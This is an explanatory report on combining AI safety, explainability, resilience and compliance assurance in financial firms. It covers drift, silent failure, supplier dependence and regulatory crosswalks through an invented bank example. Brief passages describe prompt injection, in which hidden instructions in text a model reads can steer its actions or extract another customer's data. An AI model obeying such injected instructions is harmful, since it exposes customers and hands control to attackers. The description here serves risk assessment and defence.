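# Combining safety, explainability, resilience and compliance in one assurance programme for deployed AI systems

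## What do the four functions do, and what would joining them mean?

AI assurance, a term borrowed from accountancy, is the work of giving people confidence, justified by evidence, that an AI system meets stated claims. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against standards or legal requirements, and communicating them to the people who have to rely on the system. A bank whose chatbot has drawn no complaints may feel confident in it, but that confidence is justified only if somebody has checked the chatbot's answers. The claim "the chatbot is safe" also can't be tested until the bank specifies which harms it means and how often it would accept them.

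Developers, users and outside specialists can all carry out assurance, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). An *assurance programme* consists of the people, evidence, decisions and reviews through which an organisation assures its AI systems over their whole life. Any such programme involves a provider, which builds or supplies an AI system or model, and a deployer, which puts it to use, though one company can be both.

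An organisation that buys an AI system is still responsible for it. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), guidance from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes banks that remain accountable for AI they did not build, often with little information about its training data or design. The Board put the text out for consultation in June 2026 and published the final version, with 12 voluntary practices, on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions dealt with AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

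In this invented example, a bank runs a customer assistant on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. An outside company, the provider, built the model and hosts it. The bank, the deployer, sends each customer's question to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The assistant answers 10,000 queries a day, with a staffed contact centre as backup. The arrangement is ordinary, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a University of Oxford paper on AI in regulated firms, uses a very similar assistant as a worked example.

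### Four questions about one system

Safety means that the system poses an acceptably low risk of harm to people in the setting where it is used. The setting matters because a language model that drafts internal memos can make the same mistake as one that advises a bank customer in debt, but only the second mistake may cost somebody their rent money. A safety team therefore has to examine the whole system in use: the model, the instructions the bank gives it, the screen the customer sees, and the customer's means of reaching a person.

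Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a given audience, accurately and usefully, why the system produced an output. It concerns only the model and its outputs. An engineer who wants to fix a fault and a customer who wants to dispute a fee need different explanations of the same output.

Resilience is a property of the service rather than of the AI system. It is the service's ability to continue or recover when the AI system or its supplier fails, degrades or is under attack. In the example, the service is answering customers, and the assistant is one way of doing it. If the supplier went offline for a day and the contact centre kept answering customers, the service would have been resilient even though the assistant had failed.

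Compliance means meeting the laws, regulators' rules and standards that apply, and being able to show it. Rules bind organisations, so a compliance team examines what the bank did and what records it kept. The bank can be in breach even if its assistant has never harmed anyone, for example if it didn't keep the test results that a rule requires.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework and now under revision, lists "safe", "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics that the makers of a trustworthy system have to balance. Compliance is reasonably left off the list, because it describes whether an organisation follows a set of rules rather than a trait of the software.

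| Function | Question | What it examines | Typical evidence | What counts as failure | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could the system harm someone in this setting? | The system in use | Risk assessments, tests for harmful answers, incident records | Harm to a person, or too high a risk of it | Safety or risk team; clinical safety staff in hospitals |
| Explainability | Why did this output appear, and can the audience follow the reason? | The model and its outputs | Rankings of which inputs mattered, logs of an agent's steps, trials of explanations with their readers | A missing, false or unusable explanation | Data-science or model-risk team |
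| Resilience | Does the service carry on without the AI? | The service | Maps of dependencies, outage exercises, recovery times | Disruption beyond what the organisation has decided to accept | Operational resilience team, chief operating officer |
| Compliance | Has the organisation met its duties, and can it prove it? | The organisation and its records | Compliance audits, conformity assessments, signed approvals | A breach, or a duty met without proof | Legal or compliance team |

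Job titles differ between firms, but the split in the last column is familiar. According to Shelby, model-risk functions, heads of data science and new AI committees handle questions about whether an AI system is trustworthy, while operational resilience teams and chief operating officers handle questions about continuity. Shelby adds that these functions "rarely share a register". Shelby gives no count of firms, so this account is one researcher's reading of the sector.

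### Neighbouring terms

Explainability, transparency and documentation are different things, though people often treat them as one. The Financial Stability Board defines transparency as the extent to which the relevant people receive appropriate information about an AI system. Documentation is the written record that supplies much of that information, such as a model card (a provider's summary of a model's data, uses and known limits). A provider could publish all of this and still be unable to explain any of the system's answers. In one of the Board's illustrations, an insurer adopted a language model for processing claims, and the vendor admitted that it did not fully understand how the model arrived at its outputs. The insurer then had the model set out its reasoning, but treated the result with caution because research has found that the steps a model lists may not be the ones it used.

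Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation covers how a model behaves overall, such as which facts about borrowers drive their credit scores. A local explanation covers one output, such as one borrower's score. The bank's customers would mostly want local explanations, which are hard to supply for a language model.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) distinguishes, for doctors and regulators in Britain's National Health Service, between knowing what an AI system predicts and knowing why. It concedes that the use of explainability in the service's formal assurance remains "limited and largely conceptual".

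Resilience is closely related to robustness and security. Robustness is how well the model performs in unfamiliar conditions. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces NIST's description of a secure system as one that keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. In the bank's case, a customer who writes in slang the model has rarely encountered tests its robustness, while a fraudster who types instructions meant to make the assistant reveal another customer's details tests its security. Resilience concerns what customers still get when robustness or security fails, or when the provider goes down. NIST pairs "secure and resilient" and treats resilience as a trait of the AI system, whereas financial regulators apply it to the service. The regulators' usage suits a deployer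 better because a deployer can keep a service going without being able to repair the model.

### From pilot to live service

The Financial Stability Board divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. It offers these as an illustration, not a standard. A pilot belongs roughly to the third stage, and most of the problems that an assurance programme exists to handle arise after it.

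The most obvious change is in who uses the system and how closely people monitor it. The insurer gave its claims model to only some of its claims staff, had qualified people check every output before use, and let none of the model's text go directly to customers. Those limits made up for much of what the insurer did not know about the model. The bank's live assistant can hardly work under them. If a reviewer needed one minute per answer, checking 10,000 answers a day would take about 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

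The Financial Stability Board distinguishes data drift, in which the data behind a model no longer suits current circumstances, from model drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. The bank would experience data drift if it launched a savings account and customers began asking about a product the assistant had never dealt with. Model drift would occur if the bank changed its overdraft terms, so that an old question had a new right answer. In both cases the assistant would keep replying fluently while its answers became less reliable, a failure known as silent degradation.

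Emma McGuigan, who leads the AI programme at BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, told the institute's editor, Martin Cooper, that AI has "no finite test suite". Engineers could test rule-based software against fixed requirements and repeat the process for each release, whereas small changes in the input to an AI system can produce unpredictable answers. McGuigan also described systems that keep learning from live data, but a language model from an outside company usually stays fixed between versions and then changes all at once when the company replaces it. This may be harder for a deployer to manage because, as Shelby points out, the version behind an external interface may change without notice. The Financial Stability Board found that some large banks now write notification clauses into their contracts and check vendors' release notes for new, unapproved AI features.

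Deploying an AI system can also trigger legal duties. UK financial regulators require firms to identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each (the greatest disruption the firm has decided it can accept), and stay within it under severe but plausible scenarios. The rules cover an AI system that supports such a service, as one of the resources the service depends on. An assistant that takes 10,000 queries a day may well support one, though an experiment with a few volunteers probably does not.

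During a pilot, the people who built the assistant watch it, remember why they made each choice, and can switch it off, but after launch they move to other work. The Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part three*, from an Oxford consultancy, attributes stalled pilots in regulated sectors more to this kind of problem than to weak performance: accountability is scattered, nobody clearly owns the risk, and the organisation cannot show how the system behaves under live conditions. It gives no figures, and performance does sometimes stop a launch. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that shelved a trading model after tests showed that it did not consistently beat the existing one and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use.

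### Four degrees of joining

When organisations talk about joining up their AI checks, they may mean any of four changes. These changes differ in how much they disrupt existing teams, and an organisation can adopt one without the others.

The lightest way to join the functions is a shared evidence register, a single record of test results, documents and decisions, each linked to the claims and duties it supports. Suppose the bank keeps a set of past customer questions with staff-checked answers and tests the assistant against it every week. The safety team can check the results for harmful mistakes, the resilience team can see whether accuracy has fallen far enough for the contact centre to take over, and the compliance team can file the results as proof of testing. Each team still reaches its own verdict. Shelby argues for joining at this level because drift is a warning sign for both model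 risk and resilience, but would keep AI resilience under the operational resilience function rather than model governance.

A shared argument goes further, because the functions must agree on what their evidence shows. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a claim about a system holds in a given setting. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Medicine has examples that join safety and explainability. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published research, cites work that includes evidence about explainability in clinical safety cases, and the NHS proposal would make explainability a routine part of the safety process that hospitals already follow. Neither approach requires a hospital to merge teams.

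A shared go-live gate joins the four functions at one decision point, where a system must meet set conditions before it enters or widens live use. Without a common gate, the bank's safety team might approve the assistant in March and its compliance team in May, while the provider replaced the model in April. Both approvals would be genuine, but no version of the assistant would have passed both checks. A common gate fixes the version and the date. It does not by itself supply a common argument, because the four functions may sign the same form on the basis of separate files that nobody has compared. The decision also recurs, since financial firms often start an AI system in minor operations and extend it to critical ones as they grow used to it.

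The most disruptive option is to put a single team in charge. The Financial Stability Board describes a bank that let its business lines develop AI separately, found after a couple of years that this approach had limits, and set up a central AI group reporting to the chief executive. The group chooses which uses to pursue, coordinates their deployment, and applies the same risk, security and compliance standards across the bank. The same group therefore promotes AI and polices it, so it is open to McGuigan's objection that creators should not be "marking their own homework". The bank now builds requirements for privacy, security, fairness, accountability and transparency into each stage of development, but none for keeping the service running when the AI fails.

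## What is missed when each function assesses an AI system alone?

A bank can test an AI system thoroughly, document every result and still not know how to serve its customers if the system were unavailable for a week. Shelby traces such omissions to the rules that firms follow. Some rules cover whether an AI system deserves trust and others cover whether a service keeps running, and different teams in a firm are usually responsible for each set.

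### Two sets of rules

The first body of rules, which Shelby calls the trustworthy-AI stack, contains the EU's AI Act, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework and the principles that UK regulators apply to AI. Someone working under these rules checks whether a model or an AI system is safe, fair, transparent and accountable. The system fails if it harms or discriminates against people, if nobody can see how it works, or if the law prohibits its use.

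Operational-resilience rules assume that every system will break at some point. They include the UK rules on important business services and impact tolerances, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, and a UK regime for suppliers whose collapse would threaten the financial system. The examiner assesses a service, such as answering customers or making payments. The service fails if it stops for longer than the firm can accept or never recovers, regardless of whether the broken part was a language model, a database or a payment link.

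The AI rules and the resilience rules also treat providers differently. The AI rules mainly require a provider to give the firm documents and proof of conformity, while the resilience rules require the firm to know whether it could find another provider if it lost the current one.

Suppose the bank with the customer assistant has tested it for harmful answers, told customers that they are talking to a machine, and filed the provider's documents, but has also closed its contact centre to save money. A reviewer working from the AI rules would be satisfied, because the file is accurate and the assistant is good. But if the provider withdrew the model, customers would have nobody to ask. The reverse can also happen, though Shelby spends little time on it. A bank could keep an excellent contact centre in reserve while its assistant gives bad advice to people in debt.

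The two stacks don't correspond exactly to the four functions. Safety and explainability sit in the trustworthy-AI stack, while compliance belongs to both, since resilience rules are law too. A compliance team that reads only the AI rules would miss duties that already bind the firm. As Shelby points out, the UK resilience regime took full effect during 2025 and the EU's resilience act has applied since January 2025, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A firm that planned all its AI work around the AI Act's dates would already be late in meeting its resilience duties.

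### Silent degradation

Firms often express an impact tolerance as a length of time, such as one day without payments. That suits a system that is either up or down. Shelby's main complaint is that when AI fails, it tends to keep running but do its job badly, which engineers of distributed systems call a grey failure.

In the paper's example, a firm uses a model to score credit applications while gradually moving into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and every availability measure stays green, but its scores fit the applicants less and less well. The firm records no breach of its tolerance because the service never stopped.

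Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 5%, and that about 4% of applicants rated at 4% have always defaulted. It then starts lending to self-employed people, and 9% of those rated at 4% default. On 1,000 such loans, the lender expects 40 defaults and gets 90. The model has had no downtime, so the 50 extra defaults do not appear in any outage log.

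Each of the four functions could inspect this model and find nothing wrong. The safety team assessed the risk to borrowers before launch, using data on earlier customers. The explainability team can accurately report that income and payment history produced a given score, even if the score is wrong. The compliance team has signed approvals, and the resilience team has uptime figures.

However, a model-risk team that regularly compared predicted defaults with actual ones would notice the problem, and the UK's banking regulator already expects banks to monitor how their models perform. So the credit case doesn't prove that specialist teams can't detect drift. More likely, the model-risk team sees the scores becoming less accurate but doesn't know which services depend on them, and the resilience team, which does know, never receives the scores. Shelby's fairly modest remedy is for both teams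 to use the same measurements and for the firm to decide in advance how wrong the scores can get before it treats the service as having failed.

Shelby goes further, claiming that AI makes grey failure "the normal case rather than the exception". The paper has no incident data to support this, and a hosted model can also fail outright when its provider's servers go down. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim that a firm which measures only uptime will miss some AI failures.

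A service can stay up and still go wrong in ways other than drift. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so investigators can't always reproduce a bad answer. An attacker can hide instructions in text that the model reads, which is known as prompt injection. If the model can take actions, such as issuing refunds, the attacker gains some control over those too. A system that acts without waiting for approval can repeat one mistake many times before a person steps in.

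### Which services depend on which AI

Nobody can connect a model's falling score to a service without knowing that the service uses the model. Shelby therefore begins by having the firm map each important business service to every AI component it relies on, whether built in-house, included in a purchased product, or hosted by an outside company. These maps are often incomplete. A vendor's product may contain AI that the firm never catalogued, or a delivery team may add a model to a workflow without telling the people who keep the resilience register. An AI committee that reviews only the systems submitted to it would miss both.

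The firm then classifies each dependency in two ways. Criticality is how much the AI component contributes to an important service, and so how badly its failure would hurt that service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without it, and it has three classes:

- A *substitutable* component has an alternative that the firm could adopt with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
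- A *degradable* component has a lesser path behind it, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, that keeps the service within its impact tolerance.
- An *irreducible* component has no workable fallback, so the service fails when the component does.

Shelby combines the two classifications into four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Without the AI component | Treatment | Example from the paper |
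|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Assurance from the provider, exit planning, attention from the board, engineering work to make the component replaceable | A transaction-monitoring model whose predecessor the firm has scrapped |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | A tolerance for running without the AI, and regular rehearsals of doing so | A customer assistant with a staffed contact centre behind it |
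| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Containment, and a watch for its spread into critical services | None |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control | None |

These descriptions cover five of the six combinations of criticality (two levels) and substitutability (three classes). The missing combination, a low-criticality component with a manual backup, presumably belongs in Tier 4.

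The transaction-monitoring example is the best argument for the matrix. A firm replaces a rules engine, which flagged suspicious payments by fixed criteria, with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 2 if the firm keeps the old engine in working order, but in Tier 1 if the firm scraps it. Because the model's accuracy, documentation and explanations are identical in both cases, reviewers who examined only the model could not tell which tier it belonged in.

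The customer assistant starts in Tier 2 because contact-centre staff can take over its work. Shelby worries less about the assistant breaking than about the firm cutting those staff once the assistant seems to be doing well. Each cut would push the assistant towards Tier 1, even though nobody had changed the AI. Finance or personnel might decide on the cuts, and neither normally reports to an AI review.

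The sorting depends on judgement. Two managers could disagree about whether three weeks is an acceptable time to change supplier, and the answer might decide whether a dependency belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2. Shelby concedes that the thresholds are asserted and proposes a numerical score as future work. The three examples are "stylised", so they illustrate the method without testing it on a real firm.

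### One supplier behind several services

Shelby's remaining example does not fit in a single place in the matrix. One company uses the same language model for its customer assistant, several internal productivity tools, and a program that reads documents when new customers join. The paper says that perhaps none of these uses is critical on its own, which seems inconsistent with its rating of the assistant as highly critical. Even so, the company could approve each use separately and never notice that one outage would stop them all.

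If each supplier fails on one day in 200, independently of the others, the firm would lose all three uses on the same day about once in 8 million days with three separate suppliers. With one shared supplier, it would lose all three on one day in 200. Sharing a supplier does reduce the number of days with any outage, from about three in 200 to one in 200, but each outage is much worse. The contact centre may have to cover for the assistant on the same day that staff lose their own tools.

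Real suppliers don't fail independently. According to Shelby, the infrastructure beneath AI models is even more concentrated than the supply of models, so a firm's two model providers might both rent computers from the same cloud company. FIN.'s *FCA reflects on operational resilience regime one year on*, a legal news item, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, cited disruptions at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare in 2025 as proof of how much resilience matters. Those were cloud failures rather than model failures, but a hosted model can't run without the cloud service it depends on.

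Firms also struggle to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk frameworks. The FCA called this a "challenge" after speaking to about 140 firms during 2025, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). A joined-up programme would help a firm count how many of its services use one supplier, but not how many competitors use that supplier too. Shelby leaves that question to the authorities, in particular the UK Treasury, which can bring a supplier under direct oversight by designating it a critical third party.

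### Do firms really work this way?

Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard say existing UK rules on senior managers, model risk, operational resilience and outsourcing already apply to AI and can cover its risks. Shelby mostly agrees but criticises firms, which may assess an AI system under one set of rules and never enter it in the records that the other set requires. Regulators have begun to connect these subjects. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads a joint statement that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued in May 2026 as a sign that firms should stop treating cyber resilience as separate from AI governance.

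Evidence on whether firms keep the subjects apart is patchy. The trade publication A-Team Insight comes closest to confirming Shelby's account. It notes that new UK reporting rules assume a firm can connect its incidents, services and outside suppliers in one set of data, whereas many firms hold this information in several systems with different owners and standards. However, it is describing technology in general and doesn't give the number of firms. Shelby also expects a single register to reduce duplicated work, but gives no figure for how much work firms now duplicate.

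Surveys by the regulators give a less gloomy picture. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, a law firm's summary, says that 75% of firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey of November 2024 already used AI, and that foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) accounted for 17% of uses. Most deployments were of low materiality and would probably have fallen into Shelby's Tiers 3 and 4, where an omission does little harm. But the survey is two years old, and the field changes quickly.

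Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* reports that many firms in the same survey only partly understood the AI they used. These firms would have trouble placing their systems in the matrix, because it is difficult to judge a replacement for a system they only partly understand.

WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) adds that a large proportion of the surveyed firms had a person accountable for AI. This counts against any claim that AI in finance generally lacks an owner, but it is weaker evidence about who looks after a particular model day to day. In Green's *Why insurance AI pilots stall after deployment* (2026), Rob Galbraith, a former innovation leader in insurance, describes what happens after a successful pilot. A company pays for a project, and its data scientists and business experts build a model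 together. Once the model goes live, the project closes, the data scientists start something else, the business experts return to their usual jobs, and "those resources are gone". If the model later needs monitoring or an upgrade, nobody has the time or budget to do it.

This can happen at lower levels even when an executive is accountable for AI across the whole firm, so Galbraith's account and the survey may both be right. Galbraith describes only his own experience, but it agrees with the Smith Institute's explanation of why pilots stall. In an assurance programme, if only the project team knows how the functions' work is connected, that knowledge will be lost when the team disbands.

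### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The most recent evidence from a regulator is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practices and areas for improvement published on 19 October. Its examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, conversations with industry, and testing schemes, including AI Live Testing. A committee of MPs had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. Firms liked the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI, but a briefing in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) explains that they found it hard to work out how the existing rules applied to new situations.

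The briefing lists three subjects: the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones, under a rule called the Consumer Duty; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The FCA thus put harm to customers and continuity of service in one document, which fits Shelby's view of where supervision is heading. The briefing doesn't list explainability, so a firm that organised its programme around the three subjects might give it too little attention.

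The insurance trade press reported that the FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026). This independently supports looking at suppliers as well as systems. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement in response. That figure covers AI failings generally, so it doesn't show that teams at 200 firms fail to talk to each other. Examples that a regulator picks for their teaching value also can't show how common a fault is.

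David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). If he is right, each team in a firm may keep interpreting the rules in its own way, even though the FCA decided to cover the subjects together.

### The case for separate reviews

There is a reasonable argument for letting specialists assess AI systems separately. A resilience tester routinely asks what happens if a supplier suddenly stops operating, a statistician notices that actual defaults differ from predicted ones, and a lawyer spots the missing notice to customers. A generalist with one long checklist might do all of this worse. The Financial Stability Board's example of a central AI group with no requirement for keeping the service running suggests that a general review can omit a specialist's question entirely.

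In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone says that AI brings different risks to different parts of an insurer's business, and that each use needs its own controls. Bradley is talking about uses of AI rather than teams of reviewers, but the reasoning also applies to teams, because one that knows claims handling well will think of failures that a team responsible for everything might miss.

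Separate reviews also give a firm more than one chance to catch a mistake. Suppose two reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. If they work independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's conclusion, both will miss it 20% of the time. Joint meetings and shared forms make such deference easier.

This is a good reason to keep the verdicts separate, but not the facts behind them. A model-risk specialist can't learn from statistics that the firm has scrapped its old rules engine, and a resilience tester can't plan for the loss of a model that isn't on the map. All the specialists need to know which services use the system, which version is running, who supplies it and what would replace it. A firm could join its registers, as Shelby proposes, and still keep its reviews independent.

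Sharing test results is riskier than sharing facts about dependencies. If the bank's weekly test questions included none about debt, the safety, resilience and compliance teams would all see the same reassuring score. A specialist using a separate set of questions might find the gap.

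## How far can one body of evidence satisfy several laws and standards?

Rules from different bodies often require similar things from an organisation, such as a list of its AI systems, test results and the name of the person in charge. A compliance team can use this overlap by building a table called a *crosswalk*. The team breaks each rule into separate duties, links each duty to a piece of evidence, and marks what the evidence does not cover.

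To divide a rule into separate duties, the team has to settle who owes each duty, what it applies to, when it starts, what record would prove it was met, and who must examine that record. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. This duty began on 2 August 2026, a dated screenshot of the opening message provides much of the proof, and no outside assessor has to examine it. If the team matches documents to rules by their headings instead, a report called "Testing" will seem to satisfy every rule that mentions testing.

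### The rules as they stand

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mostly on what a system is for. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, give deployers clear instructions, design it so that people can oversee and override it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality-management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

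The high-risk uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A bank's credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk, but an assistant that only answers customers' questions probably is not.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, took effect on 27 July 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

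The delay did not cover the Act's transparency article, which sets out the duty to be open with the public and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's briefing. AKOS adds that providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December to meet the article's separate rules for generated content if their systems were on the market before 2 August.

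Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an AI system that supports a financial service counts as ordinary information technology. Shelby explains that the firm must therefore include the system when it manages technology risk, tests resilience, reports incidents and oversees suppliers.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance therefore covers a US bank's credit-scoring model but not its language-model assistant, though the regulators still expect the bank to work out suitable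 controls for the assistant.

The exclusion may not last, since KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. In the meantime, any crosswalk that still cites SR 11-7 needs correcting. Britain's banking regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), sets the equivalent expectations there. Shelby describes them as technology-neutral but drafted with AI in mind, so generating text doesn't exempt a model from them.

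The last two documents are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a certification body can audit the organisation against them. NIST's risk framework groups its suggestions under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and nobody has to check whether an organisation follows them.

| Rule | What it examines | Who must act | Who assesses | Status in December 2026 |
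|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system, according to its use | Mainly the provider, with fewer duties for the deployer | For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider itself | Law; transparency duties apply, high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| DORA | A financial firm's technology, including AI | The financial firm | The firm, under its supervisor | Law; applies since January 2025 |
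| UK operational resilience rules | An important business service | The financial firm | The firm, under its supervisor | Binding; in full effect since 2025 |
| PRA model-risk expectations | A bank's models, whatever the technology | The bank | The bank's validators, under the PRA | Supervisory expectations in force |
| US model-risk guidance | A bank's models, except generative and agentic AI | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Internal or outside validators | Not binding; replaced in April 2026 |
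| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Any organisation that adopts it | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Voluntary; published in 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles AI risk | Any organisation that adopts it | Nobody in particular | Voluntary; under revision |

### A crosswalk for the bank

Suppose that the bank with the customer assistant is British and has a subsidiary in Dublin, which offers the same assistant to Irish customers. Both companies also use a model to score loan applications. The UK rules bind the parent, while DORA and the AI Act bind the subsidiary. A shortened crosswalk might look like this:

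| Duty | Source | The bank's evidence | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that they are dealing with AI | AI Act's transparency article | Dated screenshots of the assistant's opening message | Proof that the message survives each redesign of the app |
| Know what each important service depends on | UK resilience rules; DORA | Map of services, AI components and suppliers | The provider's own suppliers, such as its cloud company |
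| Keep the service going when technology fails | UK resilience rules; DORA | Record of a day on which the contact centre handled every query | A longer outage, and a limit on wrong answers |
| Check that models are accurate and robust | PRA expectations; NIST's "measure" function; AI Act for the credit model from December 2027 | Weekly test of the assistant against staff-checked answers; monthly comparison of predicted and actual defaults | The language model's design and training data, which the provider holds; tests of the credit model on unusual applicants |
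| Let people oversee and override the system | AI Act for the credit model from December 2027 | Log of conversations that staff took over from the assistant | The credit model, the only one of the two that the duty covers |
| Manage AI risk through documented procedures | ISO/IEC 42001; NIST's "govern" function; AI Act for providers of high-risk systems | Policies, risk assessments, named owners, internal audits | A risk-management file for the credit model itself |

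The easiest mistake to make in the fifth row is to treat the bank's good log of human intervention as evidence that it meets the Act's duty on human intervention, because the log and the duty concern different systems.

The fourth row shows where a shared test is not enough. Suppose the assistant answers 480 of the 500 weekly questions correctly. That 4% error rate suggests that about 400 of the day's 10,000 answers are wrong, provided the test questions resemble real ones. But the PRA also wants to know how the bank validated a model it did not build, and the resilience rules cover what happens when the assistant gives no answers.

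Shelby offers a crosswalk that runs in the other direction, from the work a firm does to the duties that the work supports. It has five entries:

- A register of AI dependencies supports the UK duty to map resources, DORA's inventory of technology and an inventory of systems for the AI Act.
- Sorting the dependencies into tiers supports UK and DORA requirements to concentrate on critical services.
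- Tolerances that cover wrong answers as well as outages support UK impact tolerances, DORA's resilience tests and the PRA's expectations on monitoring models.
- Rehearsed fallbacks support UK scenario tests, DORA's continuity plans and human oversight under the AI Act.
- Assessments of suppliers support the UK regime for critical third parties, DORA's rules on concentration and the AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer.

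The table lists the duties under the heading "Obligations supported", which is about right. Shelby goes further in the accompanying text, writing that the evidence "discharges obligations across several instruments at once". The table has no column for gaps, and some of the links it draws between evidence and duties are weaker than they appear. For example, the AI Act places no general duty on a private deployer to keep an inventory, although a firm can hardly tell which of its systems are high-risk without one.

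The link between fallbacks and human oversight is weaker still. A rehearsal shows that contact-centre staff can serve customers without the assistant, and a bank could pass it even if those staff had never read any of the assistant's answers. Human oversight under the Act concerns whether somebody can notice and overrule a bad output while the system is running.

### Using procedures that a sector already has

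The AI Act lets some firms include some of its duties in procedures they already follow. The European Commission's official text of *Article 17*, on quality management, sets out how in two paragraphs.

Paragraph 3 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, probably including medical device makers, that must have a quality-management system or equivalent under another EU law for their sector. They may add the AI Act's requirements to that system instead of running two sets of procedures, but they still have to meet every requirement.

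Paragraph 4 goes further for providers that are financial institutions. If they comply with EU financial law on internal governance, the Act treats most of their quality-management duty as fulfilled. They must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring the system after release, and reporting serious incidents. The AI Act and DORA set separate deadlines for these reports. Squire Patton Boggs' *The EU AI Act and Respective Regulation of Financial Services* interprets the paragraph in the same way.

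A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists who qualifies: banks, insurers, reinsurers, insurance holding companies, insurance intermediaries and other financial institutions that have to follow governance rules. It also provides for a similar concession on the deployer's duty to monitor a high-risk system.

For the bank, the benefit depends on the company. The Dublin subsidiary could use paragraph 4 if it had built the credit model itself. The technology company behind the assistant couldn't use it for any high-risk system, because it isn't a financial institution. The AI Act can apply to the British parent if its AI outputs affect people in the EU, but paragraph 4 refers to EU financial law, so its wording seems to exclude a bank that follows only UK governance rules.

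The concession also covers only procedures. A bank that qualifies must still make the credit model accurate and robust and give someone the means to override it. Firms in other sectors may have to look beyond the Act, because the July law also amended two other EU regulations, on civil aviation and machinery (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

### What does not carry over

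A record built for one requirement can omit systems that another requirement covers, because the two use different definitions. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes software that only follows fixed rules. A bank that reused its model inventory as its resilience map would therefore leave out an old rules engine that it kept as the fallback for its transaction-monitoring model.

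The rules also differ on who is responsible. The AI Act puts most of the work on providers, whereas financial regulators hold the bank responsible. If the bank builds an assistant on another company's language model and launches it under its own name, the Act can treat the bank as the provider of the assistant and the other company as the provider of the model. Each would then hold evidence that the other needs, and the bank would have to secure access to the other company's evidence in the contract.

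Evidence can become outdated before a legal duty takes effect. If the bank tests the credit model for robustness in October 2026 and then retrains it, the test results will be of little use in judging whether the model will meet a duty that starts in December 2027.

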